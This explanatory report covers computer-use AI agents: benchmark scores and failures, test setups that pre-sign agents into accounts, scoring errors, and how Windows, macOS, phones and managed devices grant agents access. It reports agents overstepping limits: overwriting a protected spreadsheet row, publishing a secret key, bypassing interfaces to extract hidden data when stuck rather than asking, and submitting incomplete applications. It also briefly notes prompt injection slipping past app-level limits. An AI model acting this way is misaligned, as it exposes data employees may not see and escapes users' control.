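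But length explains only part of the difficulty. The researchers compared the time people needed for each task with the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents (an average score above 70%), while 44.4% were hard (below 30%). This group of tasks is small, so the percentages could easily change, but several of the failures make sense given how agents see the screen.

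In a travel-booking task, for example, an advertisement keeps moving around the page. A person can easily follow it with the mouse and close it. The agent takes a screenshot, correctly identifies the close button and works out where to click, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

This differs from software engineering, where METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that an agent's chance of success depended mainly on how long the task takes a person. An employer therefore can't assume that an agent able to do an hour of programming can also do an hour of work across a browser, a spreadsheet and a mailbox.

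### Why agents left tasks unfinished

An agent that scores low on tasks with a particular difficulty, such as following a tutorial, may have failed before reaching it. The researchers therefore went through the runs of three models and labelled each difficulty as handled, blocked (the agent reached it and failed because of it) or untested. They also studied how the agents divided their effort and read failed runs in detail.

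The agents did worst when they had to keep track of information that the instruction did not spell out, which the researchers call hidden state. In the expense claim, this includes the personal details in the old report. In other tasks, it might be which of forty orders are already approved or which of two conflicting messages is newer. Clicking and writing code were rarely the main problem.

Agents also forgot requirements they had already read. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so on a long task it often continues from a compressed version of its earlier work, which can leave out exact figures. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence correctly over many steps, but when it submitted the form, the daily allowance and some details of the attachments were wrong.

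Messages that arrived during a task caused a different kind of error. In one purchasing task, a chat message replaces one of the original rules while the agent is still reading a request. Another message later revises the budget and the list of permitted suppliers. The agents often treated the messages as background and continued with the old plan. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed a colleague's approval of a Salesforce purchase.

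When information was missing, weaker agents tended to guess or carry on without it. One task involves an application for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors need for a United States visa. The applicant's financial evidence is incomplete and the agent can ask the user for the rest, but several agents submitted the application anyway. On the six tasks that test whether an agent asks at the right moment, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%, but six tasks are too few to say much about the difference.

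The agents also did little to correct themselves. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. These low figures don't mean the agents made few mistakes, since they left most of their tasks unfinished. In some runs, they noticed a problem and submitted the work without changing it.

The researchers conclude that longer runs and larger models will help less than better memory for the task, closer attention to changes and more checking. Their evidence supports this as a description of the models from the first half of 2026. It is weaker as a forecast, because newer models have improved quickly on the same test. (The researchers also found that agents sometimes did harm on the way to a result, such as publishing a secret key along with a project's files.)

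### Results since the launch

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a partial score of 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. OpenAI also described changes that address some of the failures above. It said earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that Astra does this less. In Codex, Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier work, so it does not depend entirely on a compressed summary. OpenAI did not test how much each change contributed to the gain.

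Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, from the same month, has the highest published scores on this benchmark. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists it with a partial score of 77.9% and binary completion of 41.7%, twice the completion rate of the best agent when the benchmark launched less than three months earlier. Steel.dev also lists Sai, an agent from Simular, with a partial score of 73.0% and binary completion of 28.25% at a cost of $15.70 per task.

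These results look like a ranking, but the companies ran different versions of the test:

| Agent | Partial score | Tasks finished | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June version, run by the researchers who made the test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Not reported | August version, only tasks that work offline |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Not reported | August version, only tasks that work offline |
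| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not reported | August version, only tasks that work offline |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Run by Simular, which helped to create the test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August version, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic |

OpenAI used only the tasks that need no internet connection, which may be easier or harder than the full test. Anthropic used the August release but changed some tasks and part of the grading. Such differences can change a score by about five points. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the offline tasks under the official settings but 75.4% in Anthropic's own table. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, so the published figures do not establish which of those two is better.

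An agent's partial score is also a poor guide to how many tasks it finished. Sai's partial score is only five points below Fable 5.1's, but Sai finished far fewer tasks. GPT-6 Astra's partial score is close to Sai's, but its completion rate could be well above or below 28%. OpenAI's announcement gave only the partial score, which is more flattering than the completion rate but less useful to an employer who needs claims finished.

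The improvement since June is still much too large for test conditions to explain. If Fable 5.1 finished 41.7% of the tasks, it earned an average of about 62% of the credit on the rest, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. Costs have probably fallen as well. Simular's self-reported figures for Sai work out at about $56 per finished task, less than a sixth of the figure for Opus 4.8 in June.

Both companies released newer models in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, which puts the new model at about 64.5%. But only 34% of the test's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so the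 gain may have come mostly from other tasks.

Claude Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Together with the Agents' Last Exam result, this suggests that the price of an attempt is still falling, which matters because employers also pay for failed attempts. Neither finding can be converted into a score on OSWorld 2.0.

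### Windows and macOS

Most office workers use Windows or a Mac, but most of the evidence above comes from Linux. Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues adapted the OSWorld approach to Windows in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), with more than 150 tasks. Their own agent, Navi, completed 19.5% of them, while people without help completed 74.5%. People scored about the same on the original OSWorld, so the two tests were probably about equally hard for them.

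*macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) tests agents on the Mac with 202 tasks in 30 applications, nearly all of which exist only on macOS. The best commercial agents completed just over 30% of the tasks, while small open research models stayed below 5%. The researchers also translated the tasks and the interface into other languages. Performance fell by more than a quarter in Arabic, where the screen layout runs from right to left.

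These numbers are too old to describe current agents. Scores on OSWorld-Verified have risen from about 44% to 86% since July 2025, and there is no obvious reason for the improvement to be limited to Linux. The drop in Arabic is a more lasting concern, because the operating system was the same and only the language and layout had changed. A company in Cairo can't assume that an agent will do as well on its computers as it did in an English-language test.

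### How long agents take

An agent can be accurate and still too slow to be useful. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang worked out by hand the steps a person would need for each OSWorld task (*OSWorld-Human*, 2025). Even the highest-scoring agents took at least 1.4 times as many steps. Agents spent most of their time planning and reviewing their own work, and very little clicking. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had to process a history that grew with each step.

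One remedy is to let the agent take several actions between screenshots. In the launch tests for OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190 rounds per task when it sent one action at a time and 103 when it could send several together. It also finished slightly more tasks when it could send several (20.6%, up from 18.5%), at about the same cost. Fewer rounds mean fewer pauses while the model chooses its next actions, during which the screen may change. However, the agent also goes longer without checking the result.

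Companies have also made the models and harnesses faster. OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra and says that together they completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test on websites, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Users can pay for more speed. OpenAI's fast mode for Astra runs up to twice as fast at twice the price, and Anthropic offers a similar option for Fable 5.2.

GPT-6 Astra's 40 minutes on OSWorld 2.0 is less than half the 1.6 hours that the median task takes a person. The comparison is rough because OpenAI simulated the delays and used only the offline tasks, while the human figure covers the whole test. It also leaves out the time an employee needs to check the work. Astra's partial score was 72.6%, so it missed more than a quarter of the credit on average. An employee who has to reopen every receipt to find the wrong amount may save very little of the 1.6 hours.

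## Do these tests include passwords, blocked websites and missing permissions?

These tests mostly don't include passwords, blocked websites or missing permissions. Before an agent starts, the researchers have usually signed it in and replaced the websites that might block it. Some also give it an administrator's password. The scores therefore estimate how well an agent works once it has access.

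### Signed in before the first screenshot

The copied web services in OSWorld 2.0 include MailHub, which stands in for Gmail, and VaultBank, for an online bank. *OSWORLD 2.0* explains that the copies avoid website blocks and give every run the same page layout and account history. Their different names keep an agent that has closed a tab from continuing in the real Gmail by mistake. No real bank or mail provider is involved, so none can send a security code to a phone.

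The agent can still search the open web. The machines run in Amazon's data centres, and many websites treat traffic from there as suspicious, so the researchers route all web traffic through a residential proxy, which makes it look like it comes from a home connection.

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a personal computer built for the fictional Michael Scott, the paper-company manager from the television comedy *The Office*. It holds 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and years of other records. Its 17 web apps imitate services such as Gmail, Slack and Chase, and the browser is already signed in to all of them. The 184 tasks are based on requests from users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one, the agent has to check that a colleague named Pam is in Michael's contacts and send her $100. A real bank might ask for a code before sending the money, but here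 the agent only has to fill in the form correctly.

Even with every account open, the best agent at launch, running Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed only 55.4% of the tasks. Its completion rate fell from 66% on tasks in a single app to 36% on tasks involving seven or more apps. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) lists a later result of 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Copied websites also give agents some access that real websites would block. Michael's bank runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent with a command line can request data from the bank's server without opening its web page. A real bank would be unlikely to answer such requests. The Claude models sometimes used this shortcut with the apps. In one task, Claude spent 55 rounds reading project boards this way and failed because the task required it to open the projects on the screen, which it never did.

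*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes sign-in steps as the tasks are written. The researchers used language models to draft 181 tasks for Windows office programs, then had another model rewrite any preparatory actions as conditions already met when the test begins. That model's instructions include an example in which "Log into email" is replaced with the condition that the user is already logged in. Human reviewers also rejected tasks that needed unavailable commercial software or outside services the agent could not reach.

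### The Google Drive tasks

Eight tasks in the older OSWorld use the real Google Drive, where Google controls the sign-in. Under OSWorld's setup instructions, the tester registers a blank Google account, ignores Google's security recommendations and turns off two-step verification, because a request for a phone code could stop the setup. The tester puts the email address and password in a settings file, which the software uses to sign in.

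This often isn't enough. OSWorld's *Google Account Guideline* warns that the tasks may still fail because of Google's bot detection or its restrictions on new devices, particularly if the tester uses a virtual machine, as nearly everyone does, or connects from different locations. The rules on the benchmark's official site, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, therefore let testers leave out the eight tasks and submit a score on the other 361. Epoch AI also describes OSWorld as a test of 361 tasks.

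Leaving out eight tasks can change a score by at most about two percentage points, so it hardly affects the ranking of models. But the missing tasks are unusually informative for an employer, because Google could refuse the sign-in even though the tester had the right password and the account owner's full consent.

### Administrator passwords

In MyPCBench, every agent's instructions include the password for sudo, so an agent that needs a missing program can install it without asking anyone. OSWorld's virtual machine has a fixed username, "user", and password, "password", according to its *Server setup*. The example command for starting a test passes the password to the harness. Whether the model sees it depends on the harness, but the OpenAI test prompt described earlier included the computer's password for use with sudo.

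According to Li and colleagues, the agent in WindowsWorld works through ordinary screen operations and cannot call a program's internal functions or make privileged system calls. These limits are not equivalent to those of a standard account, because a person signed in to Windows as an administrator can usually approve an installation with one click.

Administrator rights probably make little difference to most scores, since changing a spreadsheet or sending an email does not require them. They matter when an agent solves a problem by installing a tool or changing a system setting. On a managed laptop, the same agent would have to find another way or wait for the IT department.

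### Why researchers remove the barriers

A test has to give the same agent roughly the same score each time. If Google accepted a sign-in on Monday and challenged it on Tuesday, the same agent would get a different score. Comparisons between agents would also be less reliable, because a laboratory testing from a cloud data centre could get worse results than one testing from an ordinary office. The frequently asked questions on OSWorld's *Community* pages include how to set up a proxy so that websites don't identify the agent as a bot, which can lower its score.

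Safety is the other main reason. An agent that sends Michael Scott's money to the wrong person harms nobody, and any AI company can read his invented emails without violating anyone's privacy. Jang and colleagues caution that good results on their test do not mean an agent is safe to use on real accounts.

These are sound reasons if the aim is to compare models. To predict how much office work an agent will finish, an employer also needs to know what share of the tasks it can access. If an agent finishes 62% of tasks once it is signed in, but half of all tasks require an account it cannot sign in to, it would finish about 31% overall, assuming the locked tasks are as hard as the rest.

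Starting an agent with its accounts open can be realistic. An employee who lets an agent use their own browser may already be signed in to the mailbox and the expense portal. The assumption that accounts are open fails when a session expires, when a site asks for a new code before a payment, or when the agent works on a separate computer in the cloud.

### What agents do when they can't continue

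Some tests deliberately include impossible tasks. OSWorld has a few, typically requests for a feature that the program lacks, and the agent passes by declaring the task infeasible. WindowsWorld has twelve, which are closer to a test of access because some require signing in to an account for which the agent has no login details. Others involve missing files or invalid web addresses.

The agents did badly on these twelve tasks. GPT-5.2, the best general-purpose model on them, correctly gave up on three, and only when the researchers drew numbered boxes around the controls on its screenshots. With plain screenshots it recognised none as infeasible. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best overall score on the benchmark, recognised two at most. An agent from the automation company UiPath recognised six, but it finished only 3% of the feasible tasks in a single program and none of those that involved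 several. An agent that gave up on every task would get full marks on these twelve, and Li and colleagues attribute the UiPath agent's six successes to a habit of judging tasks incomplete.

All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be much better at noticing a dead end. There are also only twelve tasks, and the published score combines sign-in problems with missing files. The scoring also matches office work imperfectly, because an agent passes if it reports failure, while an employee who reaches a sign-in page without an account would normally ask somebody for one.

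By contrast, agents in MyPCBench are instructed to try another approach after an error and to declare failure only if a task is truly impossible. Jang and colleagues sorted 884 explanations for failed requirements into five types, and 129 of the explanations involved an agent giving up anyway after an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA, a slow page or a pop-up window. Only some of those obstacles concern access, so blocked access accounts for at most 15% of these failures.

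Other agents try to get around obstacles. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. The researchers found that agents tended to do this when they ran into difficulties, instead of pausing or asking the user. Such a workaround may earn full credit in a test, but in an office it might reveal data that the employee has no right to see.

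These results are only indirect evidence about locked accounts and denied permissions. A more direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with an administrator account and a standard one, or with and without a working sign-in, and compare how many tasks it finished.

### Live websites

Online-Mind2Web includes one of these barriers, website blocking. Its 300 tasks run on 136 live websites, which can block automated visitors or change their pages. In August 2026, Yutori listed a success rate of 97.7%, as judged by people, for an agent from the company Hark. Blocking evidently does not stop a good agent from using most of the public sites in that test.

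Jang and colleagues point out that tests on live websites avoid sites that require a login or personal information. A nearly perfect score on Online-Mind2Web is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use an employer's payroll system, supplier portals or bank. It also does not show that websites generally accept agents, because researchers would have little reason to keep a task on a site that blocked every attempt.

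### When a failure is the test's fault

Live websites also create a scoring problem. If a CAPTCHA stops an agent, the test records a failure that may have nothing to do with the agent's ability. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often this and other scoring errors occur by reviewing the recorded actions and screenshots from 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures.

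Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately judged all 150 attempts. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed, without seeing the models' answers. For each attempt, the reviewers decided whether the agent had really failed, the scoring script had rejected a correct result, or the task had been impossible.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrongly marked as failures |
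|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software from ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions answered on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the script rejected its answer. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from Google.

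Dong and colleagues count a task as broken when a CAPTCHA blocks the agent. This is reasonable for measuring ability, since the agent never had a chance to answer the question. But an office worker whose agent is blocked by the same CAPTCHA doesn't get an answer either, so a forecast of how much work agents will finish should count the attempt as a failure.

The overall error rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% based on 150 attempts, and the rates for individual benchmarks are much less certain. The attempts were also hard to judge. Of the 104 failures that everyone reviewed, one AI model judged 7.7% to be wrongly marked, while one human group judged 20.2% to be.

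The researchers examined only failures, so they could find only scoring errors that make agents look worse than they are. A script can also pass work that is wrong, and the study didn't measure how often that happens. It therefore can't establish whether the benchmarks' overall scores are too low or too high.

Fixing the scripts would raise a strong agent's score only slightly. In the OSWorld sample, scripts had rejected correct work in 14% of the failures. If the same rate applied to an agent that fails 14% of the tasks, fixing the scripts would raise its score by about two percentage points. The share of failures caused by faulty scripts is probably higher for the best agents, though, because they make fewer real mistakes while the scripts still reject correct answers.

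In 122 of the 150 attempts, the agent had really failed. Clicking the wrong control, losing track of earlier information and misusing a tool together caused only 13.9% of these failures. The most common cause, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. In WorkArena, one agent clicked a button labelled "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. An agent that does this could easily do the same with a button its account has no permission to use.

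## What do Windows, macOS and company-managed computers let an agent do?

An agent that an employee starts on a work laptop normally runs under the employee's account, so the computer treats its actions as the employee's own. If the employee has permission to delete a contract from a shared drive, the agent can delete it too, and the log records the employee's name.

This makes it hard to give an agent less access than the employee has, or to tell later which of them took an action. Microsoft mainly addresses this by giving the agent its own account. Apple leaves the agent in the user's account and limits what each program may do there.

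### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft introduced agent accounts in October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a user's programs (*Securing AI agents on Windows*). The agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights. The user shares files with it as they would with a relative or colleague who has an account on the computer, and can withdraw access at any time. Programs the agent opens also run under its account, so Windows can distinguish its work from the user's.

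The agent works in an agent workspace, a second Windows session with its own desktop. An employee can write emails on one desktop while the agent fills in a spreadsheet on the other, and can watch the agent or take over. The workspace also limits what the agent sees of the employee's own desktop, so a private message there is less likely to end up in a screenshot. Windows treats the agent much like a second user, so in the preview, people who shut down the computer during a task could get a mistaken warning that someone else was still using it.

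Most of an employee's files are in a user profile, a folder that other standard accounts normally can't open. An agent can request access to six folders inside it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six, and users could prevent this only by turning the feature off. Microsoft added consent rules in December 2025, so Windows now prompts the user by default when an agent requests the folders, and the user can set each agent to "always allow", "ask every time" or "never allow". As Microsoft describes them, these options apply to all six folders together, so an employee can't use them to allow access to Downloads but not Documents.

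In late 2025, the news site Windows Latest objected that Microsoft was warning users about agents leaking data while giving agents access to some of the most personal places on a PC. The consent rules partly address this objection, but many office tasks need the Documents folder, and an employee who grants access to it exposes everything stored there, including files the task doesn't need.

Outside the user profile, the agent can open any folder that every signed-in account can open, and use any program installed for all users. An administrator can keep a program away from the agent by installing it only for particular users.

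The separate account may also cut the agent off from things the employee relies on, such as saved sign-ins. Browsers keep these in the user profile, outside the six folders. An agent that opens Chrome under its own account will therefore probably not be signed in to the expense portal, even if the employee is signed in on the other desktop.

These protections apply only to agents that use the workspace. Windows generally lets an ordinary desktop program capture the screen and send clicks to other ordinary programs without asking the user. An agent that an employee installs and runs as a normal program can therefore reach almost everything the employee's account can. The agent's maker may add limits. For example, Anthropic's Claude app works only in applications the user has approved, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Computer Use* (2026). But on Windows, the app has to enforce that limit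 itself.

### Session isolation and agent identities

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers, a set of tools for developers. The developer specifies what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs.

The tools offer two main kinds of separation. Process isolation restricts which files and internet addresses a single program can use. It suits unchecked code that a model has just written, and GitHub already uses it in the command-line version of Copilot. Session isolation, which is closer to the agent workspace, gives the agent a separate session and account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard, mouse and keyboard. If an employee copies a password to the clipboard, an agent in an isolated session can't read it there.

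Windows also gives the isolated session an identity, either local or from Entra, Microsoft's directory of a company's users and devices. Windows attributes everything the agent does in the session to that identity, so if a contract disappears from the laptop, the IT department can check whether the employee or the agent deleted it.

The first release of session isolation supports only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop to click on, so it is more useful for agents that run commands than for agents that work through the screen. An agent that has to click through an old claims program would need the interactive version, which Microsoft left for a later release.

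The features are at very different stages:

| Windows feature | Latest status from Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and agent workspace | Experimental preview for volunteer testers in December 2025, off by default |
| Process and session isolation | Announced in June 2026, with an early preview to follow shortly afterwards |
| Small virtual machines and Linux containers for agents | Planned |
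| Windows 365 for Agents, which runs agents on PCs in the cloud | Generally available since at least June 2026 |

The agent workspace is either on or off for everyone who uses the computer, and an employee with a standard account can't try it without the IT department's help.

### Seeing and clicking on a Mac

A Mac also checks the account's permissions, and then the program's. Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, programs have needed the user's consent to open files in places such as Documents, Downloads and the Desktop. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that programs also need permission to control other programs, because they could otherwise get around these limits. Without this rule, an agent with no access to Documents could tell a word processor to open a file there and then read the text from its window.

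An agent normally needs both the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions to use a Mac. The Accessibility permission lets it use the accessibility tree and control the mouse and keyboard.

An agent with only Screen Recording can read an expense form and tell the employee which button to press, but it can't press the button. The same restriction applies to remote-support software, which technicians use to repair computers from a distance. N-able's *macOS security settings*, a manual for one such tool, explains that a technician can only view a Mac until its user approves remote control. An agent with only Accessibility can click and read labelled controls, but it can't see a chart, a scanned receipt or an unlabelled icon.

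When a program first tries to use Accessibility, macOS shows an alert. The user then has to turn the permission on in the Privacy & Security settings, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*. Some privacy settings can be changed only with administrator rights, as Apple notes in its guide for IT departments. These normally include Accessibility, so an employee with a standard account can install an agent but not give it permission to click.

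On macOS, the Accessibility permission lets an app both read the contents of other programs and control the mouse and keyboard. MacRumors' *Google Launches Native Gemini AI App for Mac* (2026) reported in April that Gemini needed this permission to read full pages in a browser. Gemini could not operate programs until months later, but a user who only wanted a summary of a long web page already had to grant a permission that allows it.

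### The split in macOS 27.3

In macOS 27, Apple put much of this power under a single permission called Device Control and Data Access. According to Apple's description of version 27.2, quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), a program with the permission could read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, track websites, record the screen and control any application. An employee who wanted an agent to sort a mailbox had to grant it all the other kinds of access too.

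Apple was also worried about Full Disk Access, a separate permission that opens almost every file on the Mac, including stored emails and messages. On October 2, 2026, it announced that users would be able to grant "this extraordinary level of access" only through very explicit action. Apple's reason was the dangers posed by AI agents, according to *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls* (Voorhees, 2026).

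On November 16, the second beta of macOS 27.3 split the Device Control and Data Access setting in two. One part, Accessibility, is now meant for assistive technology, such as software for people who can't use a mouse. The other, System & App Protection Override, is for programs that automate tasks or control other programs. The user can use it to give an agent access to specific applications, such as Mail but not Messages.

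A Mac user can also remove the limits altogether. According to the Apple support page quoted in *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026), the user then has to confirm that the program can read, change, delete and export all their data, control the Mac and its settings, monitor everything they do, and browse websites as them. In an office, that would include any expense portal, mailbox or bank account already open in the browser. An agent with its own Windows account would probably have to sign in to these separately.

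Apple also lets users require a program to get approval every time it needs access, and shows a blue indicator in the menu bar while one program controls another through the new permission.

The change affects only new requests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that existing permissions stay valid, so an agent that already had the broad permission keeps it after the update. Developers of backup and assistive programs can also apply to Apple for an exemption that keeps the old behaviour on new installations. An employer who wants the narrower limits will have to find and remove the old permissions.

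Tsai, who develops Mac software, found the new settings confusing. To add an agent, the user clicked a plus button, selected the program, and then either picked the applications it could control or chose to override the system's protections. Choosing the override opened a huge dialog with many red OK buttons. The Accessibility page still described the programs listed there as able to control other applications as if they were the user. If that description was accurate, the beta had not fully separated the two permissions.

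Peter Steinberger, who created the OpenClaw agent, complained that developers had asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and that Apple had instead added frightening new ones. He couldn't leave an agent to build apps unattended even on an empty Mac with no data to protect. His complaint is reasonable for a machine like that, but an office Mac usually holds colleagues' and customers' data as well as the employee's own, so there is a better case for making the user stop and confirm.

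The third beta of macOS 27.3, in early December, added an option between no access and Full Disk Access. This option, Private Folders, lets a program ask for access to specific sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The request also shows how many emails or messages the program could reach (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders*). This should help users judge a request, since a prompt that mentions 40,000 emails is harder to approve without thinking than one that only mentions Mail. All of these changes were still in beta at that time.

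### What Gemini asks for

Google added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac on November 19, three days after Apple's split appeared in beta. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents it as a way to automate repetitive work across applications and websites. At launch, it was available only in English and only to paying subscribers in the United States, according to *Gemini gains Mac computer control across apps, files and the web* (AiSeek, 2026).

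An employee who wants Gemini to rename a folder of receipts and enter the amounts in a spreadsheet must first give the app its macOS permissions. 9to5Google identified these as screen access and Accessibility.

Next, the employee chooses which applications Gemini may use, in this case the Mac's file manager and the spreadsheet program. Gemini works in a background window with a live preview, and the employee can pause or stop it. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that "always allow" applies to later tasks as well as the current one. If the employee always allows Mail on Monday to find a missing receipt, Gemini can open Mail on Thursday for an unrelated job without asking again. Gemini also asks for confirmation before sensitive operations. Cross lists these confirmations as a separate control, so Gemini would probably still ask before sending a message.

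According to Cross's summary of Google's documentation, Google warns that Gemini can read sign-in codes that appear in desktop or messaging applications. An employee who always allows Gemini to use Messages may therefore give it the codes a bank sends. The documentation also treats code editors and developer tools as riskier than other programs, because Gemini could run commands in them. Those commands might change files belonging to applications the employee never put on the list.

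Gemini keeps backups of files during a task, but they expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt. An employee who discovers on Friday that Gemini misnamed Tuesday's receipts can no longer use the backups.

The employee has now granted access at two levels, in macOS and in Gemini. In macOS 27.2, Apple's permission covers every application, and only Gemini's own software limits it to the applications the employee chose. If a fault or a successful prompt injection bypasses that limit, macOS will not stop Gemini from clicking in other applications. macOS 27.3 can enforce its own list of allowed applications, but only if the user sets one up and does not keep an older, broader permission.

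### Computers that an employer manages

On a managed computer, the employer makes many of these choices before the employee sees a prompt. The IT department sends settings to every machine at once using device-management software, such as Microsoft Intune or, for Apple computers, Jamf.

An employer can send a Mac a profile that grants or refuses a named program certain permissions. According to Apple's guide, device management can configure specific Accessibility settings. An employer that approves of an agent could use such a profile to give it Accessibility permission on every Mac in the accounts department, without giving anyone administrator rights.

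An employer can also stop an agent from running at all. In macOS 27, Apple added more detailed controls over which programs may run on supervised Macs, which are the Macs an organisation controls most closely. The controls cover standalone programs without a normal application window, such as many command-line agents.

Blocking the program may be the only practical option if the agent's maker offers the employer no controls. In October 2026, Claude's desktop computer use was a beta for individual Pro and Max subscribers, and Anthropic did not offer it on Team or Enterprise plans. As Digital Matters points out, this meant there was no administrator's console for it. A company that wanted to restrict an employee's personal subscription had to do so on the computer. GitHub, however, lets an organisation turn off Copilot's computer use centrally.

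Employers can't deny the Accessibility permission to every program without risking problems with their own security software, which may depend on it. Microsoft sells a program that detects confidential data leaving a company's Macs. From August 2026, on Macs where Accessibility is off, it treats Safari, Chrome and Firefox as forbidden browsers and applies its upload rules regardless of the website. Microsoft warned that this could cause more blocked uploads and false alarms. The IT department therefore has to decide program by program, allowing the permission for the security software and perhaps refusing it for the agent.

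An operating system update can also block a program that an employer has approved. In August, dmccluskey (2026) told other Mac administrators in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* that there seemed to be no way to manage the new Device Control and Data Access prompts. *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a post on Apple's developer forum, described a company that had used Jamf to grant a security program the Accessibility permission. The profile worked on the two previous versions of macOS but had no effect on the beta. Both reports concern test versions of macOS 27.0, so the problems may not have reached the finished release.

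On Windows, Intune policies can require agents to run in Microsoft's isolated containers and control which files they may open. Agent 365, Microsoft's service for supervising agents, can also find agents that employees are running on their own PCs. Without this detection, an agent that an employee starts as an ordinary program would be hard to distinguish from the employee in the company's records. Detection started with OpenClaw, and Microsoft planned to add GitHub Copilot's command-line version and Anthropic's Claude Code.

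### Why employers use a computer in the cloud

An employer can avoid many of these problems by keeping the agent off the employee's laptop. In Windows 365 for Agents, the agent works on a Cloud PC, a complete Windows computer hosted in a data centre and managed by the employer through Intune. If someone takes control of the agent, the damage is limited to the Cloud PC, which the employer can delete, and any accounts the agent has signed in to.

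A Cloud PC is also easier to manage. The employer can give every agent the same programs and settings, with no private messages or family photos on the disk. The agent doesn't compete with the employee for the mouse, and it can keep working when the employee's laptop is closed. Claude's desktop computer use works only while the computer is awake and the Claude app is open.

But somebody first has to install the claims program, connect the shared drive and arrange a sign-in for the expense portal, and some websites may treat connections from a data centre as suspicious. An employer is most likely to find this setup worthwhile for repetitive work, such as entering 500 supplier invoices a week, because it has to prepare the machine only once. An agent on the employee's laptop is more convenient for a one-off task that depends on what the employee has open at the time.

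### Phones

Phones are stricter, because each app runs in isolation and normally can't read another app's files or press its buttons. Google has made an exception for its own agent on Android. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini works in a virtual phone environment on the device, and the user can watch it or take control. It needs a permission called screen automation, which lets it read and operate other apps' screens. An ordinary iPhone app can't press buttons in another app, so an agent on an iPhone depends on the functions that other apps offer. Macs have moved a little closer to the phone model. According to Apple's release notes, as quoted in The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026), macOS 27 no longer shows a prompt when a program tries to open another developer's protected app data, and it refuses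 access unless the user has changed the settings.

### Who can grant access

The table assumes that the employer has not already blocked the agent.

| System | Who lets the agent see the screen and click | Who gives it the user's files | What an employer can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, agent started as an ordinary program | The employee, by starting it | Nobody needs to, because it can open what the employee can | Which programs may run |
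| Windows agent workspace (preview) | An administrator, by turning on the feature | The user, for six folders, separately for each agent | Whether the feature is on |
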